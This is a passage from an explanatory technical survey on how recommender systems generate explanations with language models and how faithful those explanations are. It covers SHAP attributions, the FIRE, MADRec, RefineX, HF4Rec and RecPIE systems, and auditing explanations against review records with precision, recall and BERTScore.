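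Suppose a recommender gives the headset a predicted rating of 3.0 when it has neither comfort nor battery life to go on. With comfort alone the rating is 3.6, with battery life alone it is 3.4, and with both it is 4.4. The two features together add 1.4, but the amount each one adds depends on which comes first. SHAP averages over the possible orders:

| Order | Comfort adds | Battery life adds |
|---|---|---|
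| Comfort first | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Battery life first | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Average (attribution) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The attributions sum to 1.4, exactly the difference between 3.0 and 4.4. With n features, the general formula for feature i is:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is each possible group of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in that group, and v(S) is the score when the recommender has only those features. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, every fraction is one half.

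An attribution can differ from the effect of removing a feature, though the two are easily confused. Comfort contributed 0.8 to the headset's rating, but without comfort the rating would fall by 1.0, from 4.4 to 3.4. The sentence "without comfort the rating would have been 0.8 lower" is therefore false. This error can change the conclusion. If another headset scores 3.5, the recommended headset would drop to second place without comfort, but subtracting the attribution gives 3.6 and suggests that it would stay ahead.

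The figures also depend on how the software simulates a missing feature. Most recommenders can't run with a gap in their input, so the software might, for instance, fill in values from other users and items and average the resulting scores. SHAP usually explains a single score, so a developer who wants to explain why one headset ranked above another has to apply it to the difference between their scores.

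### Turning attributions into sentences

FIRE, the system by Sani and colleagues, uses SHAP to select the contents of an explanation. A language model first extracts from past reviews what users needed and what items offered. FIRE then groups similar phrases, such as different ways of asking for a clean room. For each group, it calculates how often the phrases occur in a user's or item's reviews and the sum of the ratings in those reviews. XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the user's opinion of the item will be positive, neutral or negative.

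SHAP then finds the features that affected the prediction most. The language model receives the names of up to five of these features and the predicted opinion, and writes 20 to 30 words that connect one of the user's needs with a feature of the item. Unlike the prompts for LLMXRec or Prism, this prompt will usually differ between the two shops. Several kinds of error are still possible.

The most serious problem comes from leaving out the direction of each influence. FIRE chooses features by the absolute size of their attributions and passes neither the sizes nor the signs to the language model. Suppose the headset's price has an attribution of −0.7, alongside 0.8 for comfort and 0.6 for battery life. Price then ranks second, and the language model receives "comfort, price, battery life" and "positive", with instructions to sound enthusiastic. It may well praise the price, which counted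 against the headset.

The prompt also uses the same name for separate inputs, such as the number of reviews that mention cleanliness and the sum of their ratings. It could include the word "cleanliness" even if a prediction rose because the user had never mentioned it, and the language model might then write that cleanliness matters to this user.

The prompt also allows the model to leave out features. If it skipped comfort and wrote only about battery life, the explanation would omit the largest influence. In the example without price, it would cover 0.6 of the total attribution of 1.4, or 43%. *NEURON* (2026) applies a measure of this kind to medical predictions and reports that the text covered 94% of the total. High coverage rules out large omissions, but a text that mentions every feature can still get the direction of their influence wrong.

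Finally, the calculation may provide no basis for the required connection between a need and a feature. SHAP might find that the user's interest in comfort and the headset's battery life each raised the score, but that doesn't mean the battery life satisfied the wish for comfort. Sani and colleagues show such failures, including an explanation in which attentive staff and spacious bathrooms match the user's expectations for convenient dining. When all the top features describe the user, the explanation may contain no item feature.

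Passing the signs to the model reduces the first problem but doesn't remove it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested how accurately language models turn SHAP values into text about decisions such as granting credit. The two small models in the test stated the direction of a feature's influence correctly only 71% to 76% of the time. In 86% of the sign errors across all models, the text presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Many mistakes involved facts that sound bad but had counted in the applicant's favour, such as having no checking account. The models described these facts according to how they sound instead of following the SHAP values. A recommender could easily have the same problem, for example if a high price raises a product's score for a shopper who usually buys expensive brands.

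Mistakes like these are fairly easy to detect because the correct answers are in the table of attributions. *How good is my story?* (2024) uses a second language model to extract the claims from a text, then checks the order of importance and the directions they state against the SHAP values. It handles separately any assumptions that the writing model added, since the table can't confirm them. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) sends any errors back to the writing model for correction. A developer of a system like FIRE could do the same after adding the attributions' signs and sizes to the prompt. These checks only compare the text with the attributions, so they can't detect attributions that misrepresent the recommender.

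### How FIRE performed

Sani and colleagues compared FIRE with six versions of earlier systems on TripAdvisor hotels, Amazon films and Yelp restaurants. Its predictions were about as accurate as theirs, so using inputs that people can read reduced accuracy little or not at all. FIRE's F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.73 on TripAdvisor, 0.72 on Amazon and 0.65 on Yelp. The best rival scores were 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63.

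For the explanations, they measured "alignment", or how often the text reflected the right need and the right item feature. The correct answers came from the user's actual review of the item:

| | TripAdvisor | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| User need, FIRE | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| User need, PRAG | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Item feature, FIRE | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Item feature, PRAG | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

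FIRE did better than PRAG, the strongest rival, on two of the three datasets. But an explanation scores well on this measure when it matches what the user later writes. If SHAP showed that location drove a prediction and the guest later wrote about breakfast, a faithful explanation would score zero. The choice of measure is surprising because Sani and colleagues argue against treating reviews as explanations.

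The tone of FIRE's explanations matched the predicted opinion well, which is unsurprising because the prompt states the prediction and specifies the tone. The explanations were also varied, with between 91% and 99% unique sentences.

In the human evaluation, 18 annotators rated how well the language model had done three jobs: extracting needs and features from reviews, scoring alignment, and checking the structure of explanations. Each job had 100 samples, with four ratings per sample, and the average ratings were 4.1, 4.5 and 4.3 out of 5, respectively. These ratings support the automated steps in the evaluation. None of the tests compares the finished explanations with the SHAP values, so the claim that the explanations are faithful rests on the system's design.

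### A recommender with readable parts

The developer can avoid the need for attributions by choosing a recommender whose calculation people can follow. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, used a form of matrix factorisation, which compresses the table of ratings X into two smaller tables:

X ≈ W H

The numbers in W and H have a clear meaning, which is unusual. Each column of W contains the ratings that an imaginary type of user would give every film, on the normal scale from 1 to 5. Each column of H describes a real user as a mixture of these types, with shares that sum to one.

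Suppose a user is 50% type A, 30% type B and 20% type C, and the types would rate a film 4.8, 4.0 and 3.0. The predicted rating is 2.4 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 4.2. If type B would rate a second film 3.0 and the other types would rate both films equally, the second film's predicted rating is 3.9. Type A contributes most to the first film's rating, but the difference of 0.3 comes entirely from type B, so the model also shows why one film ranks above the other.

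The types still need descriptions. Manderlier and colleagues used five types and gave a language model the titles and genres of 100 films, along with each type's predicted ratings of them. The model gave each type a name, such as "The Epic Enthusiast" or "The Dark Explorer", and wrote a short portrait of it. The prompt required the portraits to be clearly different, so they may exaggerate the contrasts between types. The arithmetic remains exact, but an explanation that relies on an inaccurate portrait can be wrong.

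The researchers then tested explanations on students and staff at their university in Belgium. First, 440 people each rated ten films, and the researchers trained the recommender on these ratings and those of about 135,000 users of the film site MovieLens. Then 326 of the participants each evaluated three recommended films. One group saw no explanation, and the other groups saw explanations based on the model's user types, on films the participant had liked, or on both.

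Explanations had no detectable effect on how much participants liked the recommended films. Compared with people who saw model-based text, those who saw history-based text gave higher ratings for how well it helped them understand why the system recommended a film (p = 0.037) and how the system works (p = 0.044). The combined text scored lower than both others on helping people make an informed decision and on overall satisfaction. All the significant differences were small or negligible, and the median answer was 4 out of 5 for every question in every group.

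Manderlier and colleagues conclude that the most truthful explanations are not always the most effective, but their prompts make this hard to judge. The model-based prompt explains the factorisation to the language model but forbids any mention of it or of the weights given to user types. It also asks for a text that sparks curiosity. One resulting explanation recommends *Jurassic Park* for its "mix of epic action and deeper reflections on human ambition". Readers couldn't tell from this that the system combines the ratings of several user types. Participants in this group complained that the text was vague and could apply to any film, so the low transparency ratings may reflect the details the prompt excluded. The study doesn't show how people would respond to a plain description of the calculation.

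The history-based text also has some connection to the calculation. The user's mixture of types is determined by their past ratings, so a film they liked may have affected the recommendation, even though the recommender doesn't directly compare new films with old ones. But the prompt doesn't indicate which films mattered, and the language model picks the ones that make a good comparison.

The combined text is the closest of the three to a multi-perspective explanation, but adding a second kind of ground did not improve it. The researchers suggest that it overloaded readers or lacked coherence. Several participants couldn't see the connection between the recommended film and the films in the explanation. All three prompts limited the explanation to two sentences, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause.

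None of the explanations mentioned that chance played a part in the selection. To increase variety, the system drew three films at random from a pool of up to 20 with predicted ratings of at least 4. It slightly favored films with higher predicted ratings, so a film with a predicted 5.0 was 1.25 times as likely to be drawn first as one with 4.0. A faithful explanation might have read: "People with your mix of tastes tend to rate this film highly, and we picked it partly at random from a group of such films."

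## Producing and combining explanations from several perspectives

Even when the prompt contains good grounds for a recommendation, a developer still has to get several explanations from a language model and usually combine them into one text. The developer can write a separate prompt for each perspective, have models with different roles debate, or train one model on reasoning from several viewpoints. Another step then merges or revises the drafts.

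All of these procedures favour some texts over others through filtering, scoring or training. A developer who needs faithful explanations should check whether the procedure rewards a text that matches the cause of the recommendation. The methods below mostly reward other things, such as a correct label or a persuasive tone.

### One prompt per perspective

In *Thinking Broad, Acting Fast*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used separate prompts to have a model judge how well products on the shopping site AliExpress match a search query. These judgments are easier to check than recommendations because human annotators have labelled the right answers.

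One method uses three prompts with a language model of 14 billion parameters. With the user-intent prompt, the model reasons like a shopper about what the product is for. With the structured-analysis prompt, it compares the product with the query attribute by attribute. With the business-rule prompt, it applies the platform's rules for ambiguous cases, such as telling a main product from its accessories.

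The prompts were good at catching different mistakes. The user-intent prompt caught products from the wrong category well, and the structured-analysis prompt did the same for products of the wrong brand or model. Structured analysis did poorly on finer attributes, which often depend on business rules. The business-rule prompt handled these better.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether using prompts from different perspectives helped more than repeating one prompt. A single attempt with the user-intent prompt, the best of the three, gave the right label 64.61% of the time. When they ran that prompt three times, at least one attempt was right in 72.59% of cases. When they ran each of the three prompts once, this rose to 77.52%, about five percentage points higher. However, the two higher figures include cases where only one attempt was right, and picking out that attempt requires knowing the correct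 answer. A live system doesn't have that answer, and even training data usually has no label for the cause of a recommendation.

The researchers then trained one model to use all three perspectives. They ran the prompts on labelled examples, kept only the reasoning that ended in the correct label, and trained the model on the pooled results with a prompt that names no perspective. Next, for cases that at least one perspective had got wrong, they paired reasoning that led to a wrong label with reasoning that led to the right one, and trained the model to prefer the correct reasoning. If shopper-style reasoning fails on a certain kind of query and an attribute check succeeds, the model should learn to check attributes for such queries.

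Both training steps reward a correct label, whether or not the written reasoning produced it. For example, the model might reject a product because of its brand while its written reasoning discusses the intended use, and the filter would keep that reasoning because the label is right.

The trained model is too slow for live search, so Qiu and colleagues distilled it into a much smaller one. A separate network converts the large model's written reasoning into a list of numbers. The small model learns to produce similar numbers from the query and the product title, and uses them to choose a label. In a live test, advertising revenue per thousand impressions rose by 1.42% and the click-through rate by 0.48%. The small model writes no text, so another model would have to write any explanation for shoppers afterwards, with the usual problems of post-hoc explanations.

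### Agents that debate

Drafts written from separate prompts cannot respond to each other. *MADRec* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two agents with different perspectives criticise each other and can change the ranking. A conventional recommender first shortlists 30 items. The Interaction Agent, a language model instructed to look for patterns in the user's behaviour, scores the items from 0 to 1 and gives reasons. The Semantic Agent, which uses the same language model but focuses on the items' content, reads this and replies with its own scores and reasons. After a second round, a Judge Agent reads the whole debate and decides how much weight to give each side.

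The Semantic Agent has to support each score with a factual claim about the item and a passage from the item's record. A separate verifier estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim. The system then calculates:

semantic score = preference × stated confidence × support

final score = w_I × interaction score + w_S × semantic score

The two weights sum to one. Suppose the Semantic Agent gives film A a preference of 0.9 with a confidence of 0.9, and the verifier puts the support at 0.8. The semantic score is about 0.65. If the Judge sets the weights at 0.8 for interaction and 0.2 for semantics, the result might look like this:

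| | Interaction | Semantic | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Film B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Film A beats film B because of its interaction score, even though the semantic scores slightly favour film B. The Semantic Agent's text about film A may well be the nicer one to show a user, since it comes with a verified claim about the film, but it would be wrong as an explanation of why A beat B.

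The debate can also mix the perspectives together. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, the user next watched *Vertigo*, which the Interaction Agent had left out of its first top ten because little behavioural data supported it. The Semantic Agent connected the film with the user's taste for classic psychological suspense, the Interaction Agent moved it up in the second round, and it finished third. This improved the recommendation, but the second-round "interaction" score partly reflects an argument about content, so an explanation that attributes it to viewing patterns would be misleading. A developer who wants to report each perspective's reasons separately should at least keep the scores from before the agents exchanged views.

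The debate does help accuracy. On MovieLens film data, MADRec placed the correct film in the top ten for 24.2% of users, compared with 21.2% for the strongest rival system. It also outperformed a single agent that revised its own work using the same number of model calls. In another test, the researchers removed the correct item from the top-ten list that one stage passes to the next. MADRec left the item out of both the next ranking and the final one in 1.8% of cases, compared with 11.5% for the single agent.

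The two sides' rankings differed in accuracy for 420 of 2,000 users, and the Judge gave more weight to the side with the more accurate ranking for 384 of those 420.

The verifier tests factual consistency by comparing the claim with the item's record. It comes closest to rewarding agreement with the cause of the recommendation, because weak support for a claim directly lowers the item's score. But if the Semantic Agent replaced its claim about suspense with an equally well-supported claim about the film's running time, the multiplication would give the same result. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the claim's content affected the item's preference score. The agents also receive no information about why the conventional recommender shortlisted these 30 items.

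### Revising a draft

*Enhancing Recommendation Explanations through User-Centric Refinement* (Zhang, Tian et al., 2025) refines a single draft explanation over several rounds. Its system, RefineX, takes drafts from PETER, a model that predicts a user's rating of an item and imitates reviews. In one case, PETER predicted a lukewarm rating of 3.17 but generated text saying that the user really loves the good food. In the actual review, the user complained that every dish was salty.

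RefineX revises such drafts for factuality (existing reviews support the text), personalisation (the text mentions specific features of the item and the user) and sentiment coherence (the tone fits the predicted rating).

Four language models revise the text in rounds. In each round, a Planner picks the quality that most needs work, or stops the process if the text is good enough. A Refiner then rewrites the text, using instructions for that quality and information such as reviews. A Strategic Reflector checks whether the sequence of revisions fits the developer's priorities, and a Content Reflector checks the new text with the help of automatic metrics. Both Reflectors pass their comments to the next round. The process takes about four rounds on average and is limited to six.

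On restaurant data from Yelp, RefineX raised the share of explanations that existing reviews support from 29.5% to 83.5%, and the share whose tone matched the predicted rating from 45.5% to 77.0%. A simpler rewriting method, based on the work of Luo and colleagues, reached 55.5% and 53.0%. Without either Reflector, RefineX still reached 76.0% and 70.0%, so most of the improvement came from planning and rewriting. Five experts in recommender systems also preferred the revised texts on all three qualities.

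Zhang and colleagues show the revisions for a restaurant with a predicted rating of 3.29:

| Round | Quality | Content of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | | The broth and the noodles were good |
| 1 | Factuality | The noodles were flavourful but the broth lacked depth |
| 2 | Personalisation | Crispy noodles went well with a light miso broth |
| 3 | Coherence | Avoid the oily salad and the bland soups |
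| 4 | Factuality | Avoid the bland soups and try dishes like the miso carrot cake |

Round 2 introduced new errors. None of the reviews shown describes the noodles as crispy, and "miso" appears only in the name of the cake. The final version fits the reviews much better than the draft.

The refined explanation also replaces the noodles with a carrot cake as a reason to go. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the draft concentrated on food because PETER had inferred from behavioural data that this user cares more about taste than about service or decor. If so, the draft slightly reflected the recommender's calculation, and no step in RefineX preserves that connection. The researchers also did not test whether the cake or the soups influenced the 3.29.

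Of the three qualities, only sentiment coherence uses the recommender's output. It rewards text whose sentiment agrees with the predicted rating, whether or not the text reflects what produced that rating. For example, a mixed text about soup and cake fits a rating of 3.29, but so would a mixed text about slow service and attractive decor.

Personalisation can even lead explanations to cite irrelevant grounds. When the researchers made personalisation the top priority on Yelp, it accounted for 73% of revisions, half of the texts reached the six-round limit, and the share with a fitting tone fell to 54.5%. They suspect that the Refiner kept trying to include more features. The more features an explanation cites, the more likely it is to include one that had no influence on the recommendation.

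### Training for informative and persuasive text

RefineX needs several model calls for every explanation. In *HF4Rec*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead train the model that writes the explanations, using a language model to simulate user feedback. They score the explanations on two quality criteria, which they call perspectives. Informativeness is whether the text helps users learn about the item, and persuasiveness is whether it makes them want to buy it.

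The two criteria can conflict. One of Tang and colleagues' examples merely calls a skincare product "hot", which may persuade but contains almost no information. Another gives the bottle's size and how long it lasts, which is informative but unlikely to excite anyone.

Training begins with a model such as PETER, which writes several explanations of the same item for the same user. The simulated user then scores each explanation from 1 to 3 on both criteria. Its prompt contains the item's description, the most relevant items from the user's history and examples of scored explanations. To make the examples personal, the researchers divided users into five groups and wrote three examples by hand for one user in each group. A language model then adapted these examples for the remaining users.

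The system subtracts the average score from each text's score to get its advantage, A. If three texts score 3, 2 and 1 for informativeness, their advantages are +1, 0 and −1. Training makes texts with positive advantages more likely and texts with negative ones less likely. The objective for criterion i is:

F_i = average of min[ r × A_i, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i ]

Here r is the probability of the text under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function limits r to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2 when ε is 0.2, which discourages large changes in a single update. The overall goal is to maximise w₁F₁ + w₂F₂, where F₁ is for informativeness and F₂ is for persuasiveness.

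HF4Rec recalculates the weights during training. Each objective has a gradient, g, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases the objective fastest. The system picks the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

minimise |w₁g₁ + w₂g₂|², where w₁ + w₂ = 1 and each weight is at least 0.2

Suppose the model has only two parameters, the gradient for informativeness is (3, −1) and the gradient for persuasiveness is (−1, 1). The two pull in largely opposite directions. Multiplying the combined direction by each gradient gives the approximate change in each objective per unit of a small step:

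| Weights | Combined direction | Informativeness | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (1, 0) | +3 | −1 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | (0.2, 0.4) | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The aim is to reach a Pareto optimum, where neither informativeness nor persuasiveness can improve without the other getting worse. Weighting their gradients equally would make the texts more informative but less persuasive. Minimising the length of the combined gradient gives weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which improve both. If the minimum length is zero, the gradients cancel out and no small step improves both objectives to first order.

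Tang and colleagues present a proof that their weights always lead to one of these two outcomes, but the minimum weight of 0.2 can break this guarantee. If the informativeness gradient is three times as long, (9, −3), the best weights are about 0.12 and 0.88. The minimum forces them to 0.2 and 0.8, which makes the combined direction (1, 0.2), so persuasiveness falls by 0.8. The proof fails here because it assumes that a certain multiplier is never negative, and in this example the multiplier is negative. A developer who wants both criteria to improve at every step can remove the minimum or check the signs before each update.

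The researchers applied HF4Rec to three explanation models on four datasets. For PETER on Amazon beauty products, average informativeness rose from 1.46 to 1.64 and persuasiveness from 1.78 to 2.01. Fixed equal weights raised persuasiveness only to 1.84. On Yelp, the advantage over equal weights was much smaller (2.00 against 1.97). Across all models and datasets, training on two separate scores beat training on one overall score in 19 of 24 comparisons.

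A language model also produced these evaluation scores, using the same two criteria as in training, so part of the gain may come from learning to write explanations that such a model scores highly. But ten students who rated 30 samples from each of two datasets ranked the versions in the same order.

HF4Rec does not reward explanations for matching the actual cause of a recommendation, because the simulated user receives no information about how the recommender scored the item. Tang and colleagues prefer an explanation that says a cream absorbs quickly and leaves the skin soft to one that says only that it is nice on the skin. The more specific explanation could score higher even if absorption had no effect on the predicted rating.

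The training can also change the recommendation, because the same model predicts the rating. In one example, the predicted rating for a skin product rose from 4.44 to 4.48 after training. The user had no recorded interaction with the product, so there was no actual rating to compare with either prediction, but the researchers take the increase as a sign of better accuracy.

### Training for better predictions

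Many explanations of the same recommendation could do well on criteria like these. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 one person's past visits and one recommended place, and the model wrote several different plausible explanations.

Their own system, RecPIE, selects among such explanations by how well the recommender predicts with them. As described earlier, the recommender takes in one reason for and one reason against visiting a place. The language model that writes them receives this reward:

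R = 1 / (1 + |predicted rating − actual rating|)

If the actual rating is 5, a prediction of 4.83 gets a reward of 0.85 and a prediction of 4.09 gets 0.52. Training alternates between updating the language model while the recommender stays fixed and updating the recommender while the language model stays fixed.

On Google Maps data, RecPIE's prediction error was 3.28% lower than that of the best of 21 rival systems. On TripAdvisor hotel data, its error was 0.173 with reasons for and against, compared with 0.193 with only reasons in favor.

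The explanations were also more plausible. In a study, 566 people imagined having visited a list of places and chose the most informative explanation. They chose RecPIE's explanation 61.5% of the time and one from a version without the prediction-based training 9.1% of the time.

RecPIE gets closer to the cause of a recommendation than the other methods because its explanations are inputs to the recommender. But the reward measures how accurate the prediction is, not how much the text contributed to it. Suppose the recommender would predict 4.83 from the visit history alone, and neither a text about a café's friendly atmosphere nor one about its parking changes that prediction. Both texts would earn 0.85. Subtracting the reward the recommender would earn without any text would fix this, since a text that didn't change the prediction would earn nothing. Even a text that improves the prediction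 may do so because it names a certain place rather than because of the reason it gives. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that is useful for prediction isn't necessarily faithful.

They therefore ran a separate check, removing one place at a time from the user's history and measuring the change in the predicted rating. For RecPIE, removing a place that the explanation mentioned had 1.71 times the effect of removing one that it didn't mention. The ratio was 1.49 for TallRec, a recommender built on a language model, and 1.04 for PETER. The places that RecPIE mentions seem to matter more to its predictions than the others. However, a language model that simply listed the past visits most similar to the new place might also do well on this test, since similar visits probably carry more weight in many recommenders.

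The check also can't show whether the explanation is right about why a place mattered. RecPIE's two texts about the café Red Rock Coffee both mention the user's visit to Alexander's Patisserie. The visit is presented in the favourable text as a sign that the user likes independent places with atmosphere, and in the unfavourable text as a sign that the user likes refined surroundings and may find the café too noisy. Removing the patisserie from the history could change the rating under either interpretation. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to change the stated reason itself, and systems such as PROVE-REC are designed to make the recommendation depend on that reason.

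### What merging can drop or add

A shop that has several drafts usually wants to show one short text. A language model can select the best drafts, join them, or use them as material for a new text. In the earlier example with two headsets, the recommended one led by 0.20, and similar users accounted for more than the whole lead. Suppose the shop has a draft for each ground, and a language model scores them on HF4Rec's criteria:

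| Draft | Effect on the lead | Informativeness | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have liked other audio products | 0.00 | 2 | 2 |
| Shoppers with similar tastes chose this headset more often | +0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| It has soft padding and a long battery life | −0.05 | 3 | 3 |

If the system keeps the two drafts with the highest total scores, the merged text might be "You have liked other audio products, and this headset has soft padding and a long battery life." This is true, but it omits the only reason the headset ranked above its competitor.

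Merging can also add a reason that played no part in the recommendation. To make the text more specific, a model might cite a review that praises the carrying case, although the recommender never used reviews. Even a connecting word can add an unsupported claim. One draft may state that the shopper liked a comfortable pair of headphones, and another that the new headset is comfortable. If the merged text reads "We chose this headset because it is as comfortable as your headphones", it makes a claim about the decision that was in neither draft.

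To prevent this, before drafting begins, the developer can list the grounds and their measured effects separately from the text and decide which grounds must appear. The language model may then change the wording but not the selection. After every merge or revision, a program or a person compares the new text with the list, restores any missing decisive ground, and either deletes additions or presents them as product information. In the example, the result could be "Shoppers with similar tastes chose this headset more often than the alternative. It also has soft padding and a long battery life." If the measured effects are wrong, this procedure will preserve the wrong grounds.

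## Checking an explanation's statements against the record

An auditor can test an explanation's factual consistency by comparing its claims about the item and the user with the shop's records, regardless of how the developer produced the explanation. This test needs its own procedure because, as *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* warns, people and language models may not easily spot false information when they rate a whole text.

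### Splitting, matching and counting

The auditor first splits the explanation into atomic statements, each giving one fact or opinion about one thing. "The headset is comfortable and has a sturdy case" becomes two statements, because half of it could be wrong. Each statement then needs a record that could confirm or refute it:

| Statement | Record to check |
|---|---|
| The battery lasts 40 hours | Catalogue data |
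| The ear pads are soft | Reviews of the headset |
| You praised the comfort of your old headphones | User history |
| We chose this because it is comfortable | None of these |

The last statement is about the decision, so only evidence about the recommender can settle it. For the others, the auditor counts matches in both directions:

precision = supported statements / all statements in the explanation

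recall = reference statements that the explanation covers / all reference statements

Suppose the shopper buys the headset and writes a review containing three statements: it is comfortable, the microphone is clear and the carrying case is flimsy. The shop's explanation had made four:

| Statement in the explanation | Result against the review |
|---|---|
| The headset is comfortable | Supported |
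| The battery lasts a long time | Not mentioned |
| The noise cancelling works well | Not mentioned |
| The carrying case is sturdy | Contradicted |

One of the four statements has support, so precision is 25%. The explanation covers one of the three points in the review, so recall is 33%.

Precision depends on which records the auditor uses. If the catalogue confirms the battery life and other reviewers praise the noise cancelling, precision against all the records rises to 75%. Only the claim about the case is wrong. An auditor should therefore report statements the record contradicts separately from those it doesn't mention.

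Precision is also easy to inflate. Adding four trivial truths, such as "this is an audio product", would raise it from 25% to 63% without correcting anything. Software for scoring factual consistency can have a similar weakness. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) added random but accurate sentences to inaccurate summaries, which in many cases raised the scores at least as much as correcting the errors did. Negations that left the meaning unchanged also strongly affected some metrics' scores. It is worth testing a few edits like these before automating the matching.

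### How six models scored

In December 2025, Kabongo and Guigue applied this procedure to six explanation models, using Amazon reviews of toys, clothing, beauty products, sports equipment and mobile phones. A language model with 8 billion parameters extracted the statements from each review and labelled each with a topic and a sentiment. From a review of a sweater, it kept the cute design, the cheap-feeling material and the accurate sizing, and dropped the remark that it was a gift for the reviewer's sister. A fixed rule then joined the statements into a reference explanation that begins "The user would appreciate this product because" and then lists the dislikes after the likes.

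The models came from three generations. NRT and Att2Seq are recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. PETER, CER and PEPLER use the transformer design that current language models also use. XRec uses a full-sized language model.

Kabongo and Guigue measured support in two ways. In one, a language model compared each statement with the entire opposite text. In the other, a smaller model trained on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it) compared statements in pairs and kept the best match. The ranges across the five product categories were:

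| Model | Precision, language model | Recall, language model | Precision, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRT | 4.4–21.0% | 0.3–10.4% | 4.7–24.8% |
| Att2Seq | 23.3–28.2% | 18.9–23.9% | 9.2–17.8% |
| CER | 19.1–26.0% | 11.8–16.8% | 8.1–21.1% |
| PETER | 18.5–24.4% | 12.0–15.0% | 8.3–22.0% |
| PEPLER | 15.7–25.6% | 12.5–20.8% | 7.3–24.2% |
| XRec | 23.0–32.9% | 19.1–29.9% | 5.4–14.1% |

Precision, as judged by the language model, ranged from 4.38% for NRT on toys to 32.88% for XRec on sports equipment. Even for the best model, only about a third of the statements were supported. Precision also varied widely between explanations, with a standard deviation larger than the average.

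Both methods gave low scores, but they differed on which explanation model was best. XRec had the highest precision in four of the five categories when the language model made the comparisons, and the lowest in the same four when the inference model did. Kabongo and Guigue attribute the difference to context, since the language model is given the whole reference and the inference model only one statement at a time. They found the language model's results more stable, but a developer still couldn't safely choose between the explanation models from this study.

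The pairwise results also show why precision should be reported with recall. NRT had the highest pairwise precision, 24.8% on mobile phones, but its recall was 3.7%. Kabongo and Guigue suggest that a model can get such a result by making a few statements that are common in the data. When they subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of support, XRec's average precision fell below zero in four categories, so some of its statements seem to contradict the review rather than just add to it.

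### Why BERTScore looked so much better

The same explanations had BERTScores between 0.81 and 0.90, which Kabongo and Guigue describe as very high. BERTScore is a standard measure of similarity between a generated text and a reference. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it to recognise paraphrases that word-overlap measures miss. A language model converts each token into an embedding that depends on the surrounding words. The program then finds the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities:

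recall = (1/|x|) Σ max (x_i · y_j)

Here x_i is the embedding of a token in the reference, y_j is the embedding of a token in the generated text, and |x| is the number of tokens in the reference. Precision instead matches each token in the generated text to the reference, and the usual BERTScore is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Part of the gap comes from the scale. Scores fall in a narrow band, so even unrelated sentences score high. To make the scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues calculate an average score b for random pairs of sentences and convert each score to (score − b) / (1 − b). In an example on the developers' *BERTScore* page on PyPI, a raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies that b is about 0.83 for English text with the default model. A score of 0.90 would then become about 0.41, and 0.81 would be below the average for random pairs. Kabongo and Guigue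 don't state which model they used, so the conversion may not fit their figures exactly, but a raw score between 0.80 and 0.90 is not proof of quality.

The rest of the gap arises because similar wording can carry a different claim. "The carrying case is sturdy" and "the carrying case is flimsy" share almost all their tokens, and the two adjectives occur in the same context. Work in other fields shows how little such differences affect the score:

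- *MedMeta* (2026) had six language models draw conclusions from medical studies. Conclusions from the correct evidence scored 0.835 to 0.855, and conclusions from negated evidence scored 0.840 to 0.845.
- *ReFACT* (2025) found scores above 0.85 for plausible scientific answers with the facts inverted.
- In *BackTrend* (2026), which tested predictions of research trends, BERTScore twice ranked a wrong prediction above the correct one because it rewards shared vocabulary and stock phrases.

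Stock phrases are a particular problem in the Amazon study because every reference explanation follows the same template. A model that learns to write "The user would appreciate this product because" will match those tokens every time, no matter what it writes next.

### How far a review can serve as ground truth

Kabongo and Guigue interpret the low precision as a sign of frequent hallucination, but their later work with Satouf gives a reason to doubt that hallucination is the main cause. *Rank, Don't Generate* (Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue, 2026) ranks statements that reviewers had already made instead of generating text. In one test, the candidates were all statements from reviews of the recommended item, so the system had little opportunity to invent anything. The best method's top five statements still matched the user's own review only 17.8% of the time for toys, and at most about 10%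 for sports equipment.

These figures come from stricter matching than the earlier study used, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But they show that a text made up entirely of things real customers wrote can score very low against one customer's review, because people mention only four or five of the dozens of points they could have.

The method that did best on toys simply ranked statements by how often the same user had made them about other products. It scored 17.8%, compared with 11.2% for ExpGCN, a trained neural network. Reviews evidently reflect reviewers' writing habits as well as the products. Some of the extracted statements are trivial, such as "the product is a toy", and an explanation could earn credit for repeating them.

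Extraction errors add to the problem. In a human check of 75 reviews per category, only 80–85% of the extracted statements gave information that could explain a choice. Using a second language model to remove bad statements raised this to 92–96%. The 2025 study had no such automatic filter. Even the filtered data contain mistakes. For example, from one toy review, the pipeline extracted statements that the toy suits children aged three to five, is too difficult for a three-year-old and is too easy for a five-year-old.

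A single review is a reasonable record of what one buyer thought worth writing down. To find out whether a statement is false, the auditor should check it against the catalogue and all the item's reviews, noting where reviewers disagree. Recall against a single review measures only how well the explanation predicted that buyer's opinions.

### Does the text fit the predicted rating?

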